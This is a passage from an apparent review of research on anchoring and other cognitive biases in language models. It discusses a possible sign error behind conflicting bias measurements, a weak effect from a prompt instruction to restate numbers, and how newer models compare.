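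A simpler explanation is a sign error. The simplified formula of Malberg and colleagues subtracts the treatment answer from the control answer and multiplies the result by a direction factor, k. Kraishan takes k from the benchmark but subtracts the control answer from the treatment answer. Unless the code corrects for this, every bias measured with the simplified formula has the wrong sign. That would explain why models that lean in the human direction in one paper lean in the opposite direction in the other. The result on longer reasoning would still hold, because it compares absolute scores, which do not depend on the sign.

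An instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering lowered the anchoring score on all five items, but only by 0.015 on average (p = 0.057). Even if the effect is real, it would remove less than a tenth of the anchoring.

### Newer models

The newest models in these comparisons, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, date from late 2025. Jhang's anchoring test included the more recent GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which on average hardly followed random numbers. The older gpt-oss-120b hardly followed them either. These models differ in size, training data and post-training, so we can't tell which of these caused the differences in their scores.
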